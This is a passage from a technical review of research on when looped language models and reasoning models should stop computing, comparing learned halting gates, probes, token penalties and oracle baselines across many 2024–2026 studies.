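Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's own gate with simple rules on six question-answering benchmarks, using two sizes of the model. The rules were based on the model's confidence or on how much its internal state had changed in the latest loop. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven. It did both in three comparisons, while the gate did both in two. Many of the differences were a few tenths of a percentage point. They also picked the best of several simple rules for each comparison, which gives the rules a slight advantage. The gate and the rules seem to perform about equally well, even though Ouro's makers trained the gate specifically for this purpose and the rules involved no training.

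Ouro's gate seems to stop late when the model writes text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) recorded the most likely next token after every loop in eight looped models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, this choice was already final after the first loop for 76% to 89% of tokens. Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the choice was final. The top token changed about as often on the easiest mathematics problems as on the hardest, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token, so an adaptive gate had little to exploit.

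The late stopping may be correct by the standard Ouro's gate was trained on. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in these six models, most of the change in token probabilities came after the top choice was final, and the gap between the top two candidates kept growing. If the top choice is right, these later loops lower the loss without changing the chosen token.

### When the winner depends on how the threshold is chosen

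Any halting signal needs a threshold, and *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) showed that how the threshold is chosen can determine which signal looks better. Pagadala left Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small *probe*, a simple statistical model that reads signals from the network. After each loop, the probe estimated the chance that the current answer would stay the same in all later loops. Pagadala compared the probe with Ouro's gate on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each signal, Pagadala chose the threshold that saved the most loops while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy on development questions, then tested it on separate questions.

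The accuracy limit had two versions. The stricter one required the loss to stay below one point even after allowing for sampling error, and under it the probe saved 23.9% of the loops and the gate 18.6%. The looser one considered only the measured loss, and under it the gate saved 35.9% and the probe 33.7%. Both differences are statistically clear, but the looser thresholds broke the one-point limit in five of six cases on the test questions.

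Neither version compares the signals at the same accuracy. Under the stricter limit, the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate 0.08, so the probe gave up accuracy for part of its saving. A fixed penalty per loop, in accuracy points, would put loops and accuracy on one scale. On Pagadala's averages, the probe's extra saving of about 0.21 loops per question outweighs its extra accuracy loss only if the penalty is above about 1.5 points. Above about 1.6 points, the gate's looser threshold is better, so the probe has the best of the four results only between these two values. This calculation is rough because the accuracy losses are small and uncertain, but it shows how much the ranking depends on a penalty that Pagadala does not specify.

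The trained probe also had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained measure of how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous loop. The difference in loops saved was 0.00125, with a 95% interval from −0.0041 to 0.0065. On Social IQa, a benchmark that Pagadala hadn't used to train the probe or choose its threshold, the probe stopped after the second loop on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. The gate lost no accuracy there, but it saved less than 3% of the loops.

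The probe predicts only whether the answer will change. A halting policy must also account for whether the change would turn a right answer into a wrong one, and whether an improvement would justify the extra loops.

These savings are also estimates from runs in which Ouro completed every loop, because its released software doesn't skip any. Skipping loops saves time only if the computer can regroup its work efficiently when some tokens finish before others. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, built a system that does this and obtained up to 99% of the estimated speedup available on Ouro. Loop counts can therefore be a reasonable measure of computing time when the software regroups work efficiently.

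### Training a gate on the benefit itself

A gate can learn directly from measurements of whether more loops help. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a looped block to existing language models and measured the loss at several depths for each training example. They trained the gate to continue if any deeper loop would reduce the loss by more than a small margin. This rule accounts for all later loops, so it can favour a loop that doesn't reduce the loss itself but leads to one that does. But it has no penalty per loop, so any improvement above the margin favours continuing, however many loops it takes.

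On 2,400 mathematics questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters got 54.7% right when it always ran two loops, the best fixed number. With the learned gate it got 56.9% right and averaged 2.04 loops. Since the two used almost the same computation, most of the gain must come from better choices about which questions get more loops. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a gate can respond to marginal benefit. A gate that learned instead to spot questions the model would get wrong after one loop reached 55.7% with 2.12 loops. Difficulty seems to be a useful guide but less accurate than benefit, because some hard questions stay unsolved however long the model runs.

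The result depends on Wang and colleagues' decision to require at least two loops. Without that minimum, their gate mostly stopped after one. Gates trained with the objectives of Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet always stopped after one loop, or after two with the same minimum.

### What would a comparison with the optimal policy require?

There is good evidence that some halting policies respond to the marginal benefit of more computation, but only weakly. The gain over a well-chosen fixed depth or a simple confidence rule is usually small and sometimes negative. How far these networks are from optimal halting is still unknown, because none of the studies computed the optimal policy for a given network and a given penalty on computation.

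The references they used instead are hard to interpret. Salla and Stepputtis's privileged reference responds to difficulty, but more computation does not always help with a difficult decision. Wang and colleagues compared their gate with an oracle, meaning a reference allocation that uses information the network lacks. Their oracle picks a depth at which the model's answer is correct. It reached 61.0%, so the gate closed about a third of the gap between the best fixed depth and the oracle. But picking that depth requires the right answer, and the oracle's score includes answers that are right by luck at one depth and wrong at the next, so a policy that uses only the network's internal state could not match it. Popescu and colleagues' oracle, which stops at the first correct answer, has the same problem.

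For a direct comparison, a researcher would freeze the network and set a fixed penalty per loop. They would then run the network to every depth on many problems and estimate, at each depth, how much the later loops improve the results on average for problems that produce the same internal state. From these estimates, they could work backwards from the last loop to find the best policy available to that network. The arithmetic task would suit this well because it has only six loops and a computer can generate as many problems as needed.

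The result would apply only to that network's trajectory, so researchers would also need to compare it with what a differently trained network of the same size could achieve.

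## What happens when language models are trained to stop reasoning?

Reasoning models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing, because most of their training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize the number of tokens used. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups added such a penalty, or something like it, by retraining the model or by attaching a small network that determines when it stops. These methods typically shorten reasoning by 20% to 60% on mathematics problems with little loss of accuracy.

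A model could achieve this by learning to recognize when more reasoning would improve its answer, as the value of computation requires, or by learning roughly how long to write for each type of problem. In the second case, it would save tokens on easy types but stop at the same point whether a particular attempt was going well or badly. The experiments below used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the leading systems of late 2026.

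### A reward modelled on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their reward from Russell and Wefald's definition. Let *x* be the question, *y* the right answer and *z* the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. The reward for the chain is

log *P*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*) − *γ* × (number of tokens in *z*).

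The first two terms measure how useful the chain was by comparing the probability the model assigns to the right answer with and without the chain. If the chain raises that probability from 25% to 90%, its usefulness is log 3.6, or 1.28. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method doesn't need a separate model to grade the reasoning.

Training uses a procedure called expert iteration:

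1. The model writes four chains of thought for each question.
2. A program computes each chain's reward and subtracts the average for that question.
3. It discards chains with below-average rewards, and can also discard those that led to a wrong answer.
4. It trains the original model to imitate the remaining chains, then repeats the process with the new model. De Sabbata and colleagues did this five times.

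They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that runs a similar loop but selects chains only by whether they reach the right answer. In the June 2025 revision, the average chain from Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 223 tokens with STaR to 171 with the new reward, and accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, length fell from 215 to 146 tokens and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. The accuracy gains are about as large as the sampling error. On a multiple-choice test not used in training, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.4%.

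The reward differs from the true value of computation in several ways. An agent deciding whether to think has to average over everything the thinking might reveal. De Sabbata and colleagues instead score each chain after it is complete, using an answer that the model won't have when it faces a new question. Averaging over many chains could recover the expected value, but the training procedure discards the chains that did badly. The model therefore learns to imitate short chains that were right by luck, without learning from similar chains that failed.

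The program also scores each chain as a whole. If the model finds the answer after 60 tokens and uses another 90 to confirm it, the reward does not indicate that it should have stopped after the sixtieth.

Subtracting the average also cancels the term log *P*(*y* | *x*), which is the same for all four chains, so the choice of chains no longer depends on whether reasoning was better than answering at once. De Sabbata and colleagues set *γ* to 0.1. Taken literally, this means a chain that is ten tokens longer must make the right answer 2.7 times as probable to get the same reward. On a question with four equally likely options, the usefulness can't exceed log 4, so every chain longer than 13 tokens would score worse than no reasoning. The trained models still write well over 100 tokens because training compared chains only with each other, not with answering at once.

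### A price for every token

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small network to decide, after each paragraph of reasoning, whether the model should stop and answer. Let *A*(*s*) be the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped in state *s*, and let *λ* be the price of a token. The best achievable value is

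*V*(*s*) = max { *A*(*s*), E[*V*(*s*′) − *λ* × (tokens in the next paragraph)] }.

This is the recursion for the metalevel decision problem, with one more paragraph as the only available computation.

Ehab and colleagues train the small network to output a probability of stopping from the model's internal state, rather than to estimate *V*. They first generate complete reasoning for about 40,000 mathematics problems, force the model to answer after every paragraph, and grade each answer. This gives them the reward for stopping at every possible point, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus *λ* times the number of tokens written so far. Training then adjusts the network to maximize the expected reward. This objective resembles PonderNet's expected loss but has a fixed penalty per token and no bonus for unpredictable stopping, so its exact optimum is the ideal halting policy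 for that model. Because the reasoning model is frozen, the stopping decisions can't change the value of later paragraphs.

Training doesn't always find this optimum. When the penalty for computation was low, the network tended to get stuck never stopping, so Ehab and colleagues started with a high penalty and lowered it in stages.

They also proved a theorem about the usual alternative, which is to stop once the model's confidence in its answer passes a threshold. Suppose that each token reduces the reward by 0.01 and that an agent is equally likely to be in either of two states. In either state, answering now has a 1% chance of being right. In the good state, one more token makes the answer certainly right, for a reward of 0.99. In the bad state, continuing takes 97 tokens and leads to a wrong answer, for a reward of −0.97. The ideal policy continues in the good state and stops in the bad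 one, for an average reward of 0.50. A threshold policy can't distinguish the two states because the confidence is the same, so its average reward is 0.01 whether it stops in both or continues in both.

The ideal policy earns 50 times as much here, and lowering the initial confidence and lengthening the bad state can make the ratio arbitrarily large. This holds even if the agent knows its confidence exactly and uses the best possible threshold. It is the most extreme form of the difficulty with the equation and the half-remembered date. But the theorem shows only that such cases can exist, and how often real problems resemble them is an empirical question. In this construction, the ideal policy never gains more than half a right answer per problem, however large the ratio.

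Ehab and colleagues trained a confidence probe with the same architecture as their own network, OS-Pruner. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B got 59.1% right with the probe and 65.6% with OS-Pruner. The average number of tokens was almost the same (5,501 and 5,506), so the difference must come from stopping at better moments. OS-Pruner had a smaller advantage over FlashThink, which uses a second language model to check whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, and FlashThink did slightly better on easy arithmetic problems.

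For their main results, Ehab and colleagues chose the best setting separately for each benchmark. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this saved 59% of the tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but it saved only 7% on AIME. When they used the same exchange rate for all benchmarks, five percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, AIME accuracy fell from 48.0% to 41.2%. The loss was justified at that rate, because the policy saved 3,461 tokens per problem, worth 17 points, and lost less than seven.

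The table applies the same accounting to other prices on AIME. The score is accuracy in percentage points minus the price of the tokens.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Average tokens | Accuracy | Score | Score for full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,190 | 47.1% | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 8,561 | 45.7% | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 7,969 | 44.6% | 28.7 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 6,412 | 41.2% | 9.1 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 3,516 | 33.0% | −2.2 | −50.7 |

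The policies think less when the penalty for thinking is higher, but they don't adjust by the right amount. At a penalty of five points, the policy trained for a penalty of ten would have scored 15.4, which is higher than the score of the policy trained for five, so the latter thinks for too long. At a penalty of ten, the policy trained for it scores below zero, which is worse than giving a wrong answer immediately. One possible reason is that Ehab and colleagues removed training problems on which the model hadn't finished after 15,000 tokens. These probably included many on which long reasoning fails, so training without them may have taught the policies to continue too often. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, the policies trained for penalties of five and ten each had the best score of all eight policies at their own penalty, as score-maximizing policies would.

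On AIME, the 7B model's large savings at high prices depend on forcing it to answer at once. When Ehab and colleagues let it write freely after its reasoning was cut off, it resumed reasoning inside the answer. At the highest price, it wrote 3,601 tokens before the cut and 5,220 after it, and the saving shrank from 64% to 14%. At the same price, the saving shrank less on the easier benchmarks, from 60.6% to 52.5% on GSM8K and from 60.8% to 42.5% on MATH-500. GPT-OSS-20B mostly answered at once without being forced, so its savings held up.

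### Stopping when the answer no longer changes

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) train the reasoning model itself to decide when to stop, by adjusting when it produces the token that closes its reasoning. They took 1,000 complete reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B, cut each at up to 40 points, and had the model give a short answer from each cut. They labelled a point "stop" if the answer there and at every later point agreed with the final one, and "continue" otherwise. Training raises the probability of the closing token at points labelled "stop" and lowers it at the others. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. Without this penalty, almost no response contained a usable answer.

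In one example, the model had the right answer to a geometry problem, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed to 106 and back to 107, which it kept from token 1,573 onwards. Settle therefore labels the point at 1,235 tokens "continue", although stopping there would have given the right answer.

This label is based on hindsight. The text up to token 1,235 may have given no sign that the answer was about to change. If the model had continued differently from the same point, it might have kept 107 throughout, and the same text would have been labelled "stop". An expected value would average over all possible continuations from that point.

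Training on many labels does some of that averaging. Let *q* be the probability, given the text so far, that the answer has settled. Brown and colleagues give each "stop" label a weight *w* relative to a "continue" label, and their loss is smallest when the model closes its reasoning with probability

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

This passes one half when *q* reaches 91% with *w* = 0.10, the value used for most results, and when *q* reaches 80% with *w* = 0.25. So *w* works much like an aspiration level, except that the standard is how settled the answer is rather than how likely it is to be right.

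If more reasoning certainly won't change the answer, the model should stop, even if the answer is wrong. But even a perfect estimate of *q* doesn't measure how much a change would be worth, and Pagadala's probe for looped models has the same limitation. A correction that needs 50 tokens gets the same label as one that needs 5,000, or as a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

On MATH-500, Settle still cut Qwen3-4B's average length by 40%, from 4,829 to 2,904 tokens, while accuracy went from 95.2% to 94.7%, a change within sampling error. The original model limited to 4,096 tokens used slightly more tokens on average than Settle and got only 87.7% right. Brown and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the same reasoning cut off at the first settled answer. It wrote about 2,350 tokens, as many as the *w* = 0.25 version of Settle, but got 87.5% right compared with Settle's 93.6%.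 Settle mainly teaches the model when to stop, while imitation also teaches it to write particular sentences.

With the same weight, the token savings carried over to other benchmarks more reliably than the accuracy did. On OlympiadBench, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.4% with 36% fewer tokens. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 44.5% with 49% fewer tokens. The saving in time can be much smaller than the saving in tokens. When one processor handled 32 problems at once, the total time fell by only 7%.

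### When stopping means giving up

A model can also stop by abandoning the problem and passing it to a person or a stronger system, instead of giving its best available answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong answer, and a fixed value *r* between them to giving up. The model gives up as soon as its estimated probability of eventually answering correctly falls below *r*.

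A small probe estimates this probability from the model's internal state at every token. It is trained to predict, at each token, whether that attempt ended in a right answer. This target also uses hindsight, but the loss is smallest when the probe outputs the probability of success given the text so far, which is the expected value the rule needs.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a perfect estimate, the rule never does worse on average than finishing every attempt, but it isn't optimal in general. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of success, giving up is worth 0.5, and the next paragraph will show whether the chance is really 80% or zero, with equal probability. The rule gives up at once and gets 0.5. Waiting one paragraph and giving up only if the chance is zero gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Like the one-step rule, this rule ignores what the agent could decide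 later. Davidov and colleagues' objective doesn't penalize tokens, so nothing offsets the gain from waiting. They prove the rule optimal only for a model that already writes the best possible response to every prompt, and such a model would rarely need to give up.

In their experiments, Phi-3-mini got 16% of OlympiadBench problems right when it never gave up. When it gave up on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that used only the question to decide when to give up. Out of 100 problems, the model then answers ten and gets about six right, instead of 16. This is an improvement only if handing over each abandoned problem is worth more than about a ninth of a right answer.

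*Compute When Worth It*, also presented at ICML 2026, combines the two kinds of stopping. The model stops when a score such as its confidence rises above an upper threshold, and gives up when the problem looks unsolvable according to a lower threshold. An earlier version, *Conformal Thinking* (2026), already used both. The thresholds are chosen on a validation set to keep the error rate below a limit set by the user. The lower threshold saves tokens that a rule based only on high confidence would waste on hopeless problems. If the score is confidence, any such pair of thresholds still fails on Ehab and colleagues' two-state example, because the good and bad states have the same confidence.

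### Progress or typical length?

De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether their models had learned to adapt their reasoning to a question's difficulty or only to write less. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. The 3B model's reasoning chains were 26% shorter than STaR's on hard questions and 44% shorter on easy ones, so it had become more selective. The 8B model's chains were 31% shorter on both, which preserved the relative difference in length that STaR had already produced. Even that difference could reflect the type of question, since chains for logic puzzles were more than twice as long as those for school science questions.

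A model can use far fewer tokens without reacting to its progress. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, in another paper called *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The model chooses before writing anything else, so its choice can depend only on the problem. It chose long reasoning more often for harder problems and used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. That is about the same percentage saving as Settle's, from a different model. On Countdown, a number puzzle, an earlier version with two modes ended up choosing the same mode every time. Kassenaar and colleagues found that extra tokens helped the model solve almost none of the puzzles it had failed, so it had almost nothing to learn about when to reason longer.

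*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) more directly compares a learned stopping rule with a single token limit for all questions, chosen separately for each model and benchmark. Setting such a limit is almost the same as learning an average length for each type of problem. The learned rule prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points and uses the model's confidence, whether the answer has changed, how many tokens the model has written, and how often it has used words such as "wait" to decide when to stop. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out someone's age. Its provisional answers were 99, 99, 112, 119 and then 109 three times, and it had reached 109, the right answer, about halfway through its reasoning. Both methods had to keep the share of questions lost by stopping early below 5%.

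Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed limit. The results differed greatly between subjects. On mathematics problems with the two Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit. Without the information about confidence, its saving there fell by 9.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, it saved 4 to 14 points less than the fixed limit. For three of the four models, a version that used only the number of tokens generated so far did as well there as the full rule. So Dong and colleagues' rule seems to use signs of progress in mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro those signs gave little or no benefit beyond that of a well-chosen length limit.

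Brown and colleagues tested whether Settle had learned anything beyond length by comparing points in the reasoning after the same number of tokens. They looked only at points where the current answer was right, and checked whether the closing token was more probable when the answer would stay right. Given one answer that would stay right and one that wouldn't, Settle ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, while the original model did no better than chance. Settle therefore wasn't just counting tokens. But they used only one piece of reasoning per problem, so two points at the same length always came from different problems. A model that had learned to associate easier types of problem with shorter reasoning could also do better than chance.

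OS-Pruner's advantage over the confidence probe at equal length has the same ambiguity. OS-Pruner may detect when an attempt is about to succeed, or it may have learned which types of problem benefit from longer reasoning. None of these studies ran a test that could separate the two explanations. Such a test would stop several attempts at the same problem at the same length, continue each one many times to measure the gain from further reasoning, and check whether the stopping decision follows that gain.

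The strongest evidence that a trained stopping rule can detect progress comes from Davidov and colleagues. Reading the partial reasoning instead of only the question nearly doubled Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the problems it chose to answer. A probe trained on grade-school problems also worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems, which would be surprising if it had only memorized how each type of problem usually turns out. But the probe predicts whether an attempt will succeed, not how much further reasoning would help. An attempt with a 90% chance of success may already contain the answer or may need another 5,000 tokens to reach it, and continuing is worthwhile only in the second case.

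## Do reasoning models stop when more thinking no longer helps?

To decide when to stop, a model has to compare its chance of eventual success with the quality of its current answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give an example with two attempts that each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. The model should stop in the first, where its current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and continue in the second, where that chance is only 25%. If the only choices are to stop now or to finish the attempt, finishing is worthwhile when

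chance of being right at the end − chance of being right now > price of the remaining tokens.

The value of computation is based on almost the same comparison, but it assumes the best possible continuation, while this test uses the one the model would actually produce. A model that would write another 5,000 tokens might fail the test even if the first 200 were worth writing.

Measuring both chances requires sampling repeated answers and continuations from the same point. Most studies do only part of this, so they show whether reasoning helped on average or in hindsight, but not whether the model was right to continue given the text it had written so far.

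### Returns to longer reasoning

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They gave 60 AIME problems to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish before reaching its budget, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and took its answer. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-32B, with gains calculated from the accuracy figures.

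| Token budget | Accuracy | Gain per 500 tokens since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | +3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | +2.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | +0.9 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | +0.9 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | +0.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.1 |

The gain in accuracy falls from 3.2 points per 500 tokens to less than zero beyond 12,000 tokens. The paper gives the final loss as 0.3 points, which doesn't match its own accuracy figures. With any penalty for using tokens, the best budget is smaller than the one with the highest accuracy. If we subtract half a point of accuracy for every 500 tokens, the best budget in the table is 8,000 tokens, and if we subtract a full point, it is 4,000.

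The best length also depends on how hard the problem is. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked near 1,500 tokens for the two easiest of its five difficulty levels and near 8,000 for the hardest. A model that stops well should therefore write several times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

The evidence for diminishing returns is much better than the evidence that long reasoning does harm. The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong, but their counts can't be correct as described. The counts show 79 such changes from 12,000 tokens onwards and only 31 from 1,000 tokens onwards, although the second range includes the first.

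Forcing a model to continue shows what happens after the point where it would have stopped. But the results are averages at each budget, so they don't show how much a model gained after it tried to finish. A model that tried to stop at 3,000 tokens on one problem and at 14,000 on another could have been right to stop both times. Adding "Wait" may also suggest to the model that its answer is wrong, in which case forced reasoning would help less than reasoning the model continued on its own.

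To check for this, Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked at attempts that ran long without being forced to. Accuracy was again lower for longer attempts, but that comparison has a different flaw, because models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong.

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured how misleading such comparisons can be. They had models work through MATH-500 problems and asked for an answer every 512 tokens on a separate branch, while the original attempt continued. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts still running improved, which alone would have raised accuracy by 20 points, but the easier problems finished first and left the sample, which lowered it by 24.4 points.

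The same pattern appeared in five of the six models tested. In the sixth and newest, Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy among unfinished attempts rose. So over this range, the models that kept reasoning were mostly improving their answers. This kind of selection doesn't explain the table above, because forced budgets keep every problem in the sample.

### How often does a model lose a right answer?

Zhou, Rong and Lin also ran an experiment that comes close to the comparison at the start of this section. For each of 379 attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they generated four new continuations from the first checkpoint where the model's answer was right. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. These wrong answers came from a few problems, and in 348 of the 379 attempts all four continuations kept the right answer.

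The 3.6-point loss was measured only at stages chosen because the answer was already right, so continuing could lower accuracy but not raise it. The loss therefore doesn't show that continuing was a mistake, since a model has to stop or continue without access to the correct answers. Suppose its answers at some stage are right 90% of the time, and that further reasoning loses 3.6% of the right answers but corrects half of the wrong ones. Continuing then loses about 3.2 percentage points of accuracy and gains 5, so it is worthwhile if we ignore the extra tokens.

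Further reasoning can also help a model recover from a false hint. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning in which they told the model that it had made an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning, about the same as without the hint.

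They then estimated how much a perfect stopping rule could gain. An oracle with access to the right answers, which stopped each attempt at its best checkpoint, raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion one. That is two more right answers for each model, out of 110 and 80 test attempts. The oracle also saved 39% of the tokens. For these models, better stopping would save many tokens but hardly improve accuracy, so the case for stopping earlier depends almost entirely on the price of tokens.

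### Tokens after the answer has settled

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that about half of a model's reasoning tokens come after its answer last changes. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and choosing software tools. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded when its answer last changed.

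The share of tokens that came after the last change of answer varied with the task. When choosing a tool, Qwen3-4B almost always made the same choice before any reasoning as it did at the end. On mathematics problems, it changed its answer at least once in more than three quarters of cases. On the harder AIME problems from 2026, only 16% of the tokens came after the last change.

Datta and colleagues call their figure an upper bound on the possible savings. Like Settle's labels, it relies on hindsight. Suppose that a 500-token check finds and corrects an error in one attempt out of ten. In the other nine it changes nothing, so the measure counts all 500 tokens as coming after the answer had settled. Yet the check raises accuracy by ten points on average, about three times the best return in the table above.

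A more informative test is how well a stopping rule does with only the information available at the time. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict from Qwen3-4B's internal state whether its current answer would match its final one. On multiple-choice questions, stopping when the probe was confident enough saved 483 tokens, or 38%, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Stopping at random saved slightly more tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so the internal state contains information about which tokens are less useful. But stopping with the probe still lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points per 500 tokens saved, and whether Qwen3-4B was wrong to write those tokens depends on how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth.

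A similar reduction is possible with a newer model. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a stopping rule that cut Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning by 42% in a simulated online shop, with about the same success rate.

### Stopping rules compared with hindsight

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) audited ten methods for cutting reasoning short, using five models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and factual accuracy. For each question, they recorded one complete reasoning trace and replayed it to see where each method would stop. They also computed an oracle stopping point, the smallest of several fixed budgets at which the model's answer is right.

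The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science tests. EntroCut, which uses a measure of the model's uncertainty, had one of the best balances between accuracy and token use on them.

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | EntroCut | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 80.2% | 70.0% | 86.5% |
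| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 82.1% | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 85.8% |

The oracle beats full reasoning by 6 to 11 points, but much of this gap may be luck, as with the oracles for looped models. If a model guesses afresh at each of four budgets on a question with two possible answers, at least one guess is right 94% of the time, and the oracle always picks a right one. The oracle's advantage was also very large on the factual tests, where questions have only a few possible answers, raising R1-Qwen3-8B from 54% to 73%.

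Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a separate test for real losses. They stopped recorded reasoning at random points, generated eight answers at each, and estimated how much more accuracy dropped between earlier and later points than random variation in the answers would explain. This excess drop averaged 1.2 percentage points and was largest, at 3.6, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Further reasoning sometimes made answers worse, but accuracy still rose with reasoning length on average. Most of the stopping rules failed more often by stopping too early than by continuing past a right answer.

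When a model's reasoning is cut off to force an answer, a right answer doesn't necessarily show that the reasoning before the cut was sufficient, because the model may resume reasoning inside its answer. Both Qwen3.5-4B and the 7B model that Ehab and colleagues tested often did this. Qwen3.5-4B did it nearly half the time after early cuts.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, report a larger loss. They cut the reasoning of six open models about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64% of the tokens came after the point with the highest measured accuracy, and accuracy had fallen 9 points by the end.

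But picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the peak. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50% at each of 30 cuts, so that reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will average 75%, and the model will appear to lose 25 points by the end. This effect probably explains part of why the measured loss was 17 points on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test where the models' answers often varied, but less than 2 points on MATH-500, where they were usually right.

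### Newer models and effort settings

Many commercial models now let users choose how much effort goes into reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares these settings using data from May 2026. Moving GPT-5.5 from its "high" setting to the one above it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper's efficiency scores imply that GPT-5.5 used about 1.7 times as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond at the higher setting. For some other models, accuracy fell at the higher setting.

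Higher effort can still improve scores much more than this. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens, according to figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models.

A user who picks a lower setting is in effect requiring a larger gain in accuracy from each extra token, so these models do respond to something like a minimum gain per token. But the figures are averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't show whether the model saves tokens on the problems where further reasoning would help least, as a maximizer would. The model may also reason differently at each setting, so the change in accuracy may not come only from when it stops.

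### Does switching strategy show that a model weighs costs?

Two papers from 2026 interpret the behaviour of reasoning models in terms of resource rationality and reach quite different conclusions. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that models use computation rationally even though their training never explicitly penalized computation. Their evidence comes from a puzzle with 3 to 16 binary variables. The model sees a series of trials, each showing the variables' values and the resulting output. Two of the variables determine the output through a logical function that the model knows, and the model has to find out which two.

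The model has two natural strategies. It can check one pair of variables at a time against the trials, which Hu and colleagues call permutation. Or it can take one trial at a time and discard all the pairs that the trial rules out, which they call elimination. Permutation needs little memory, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

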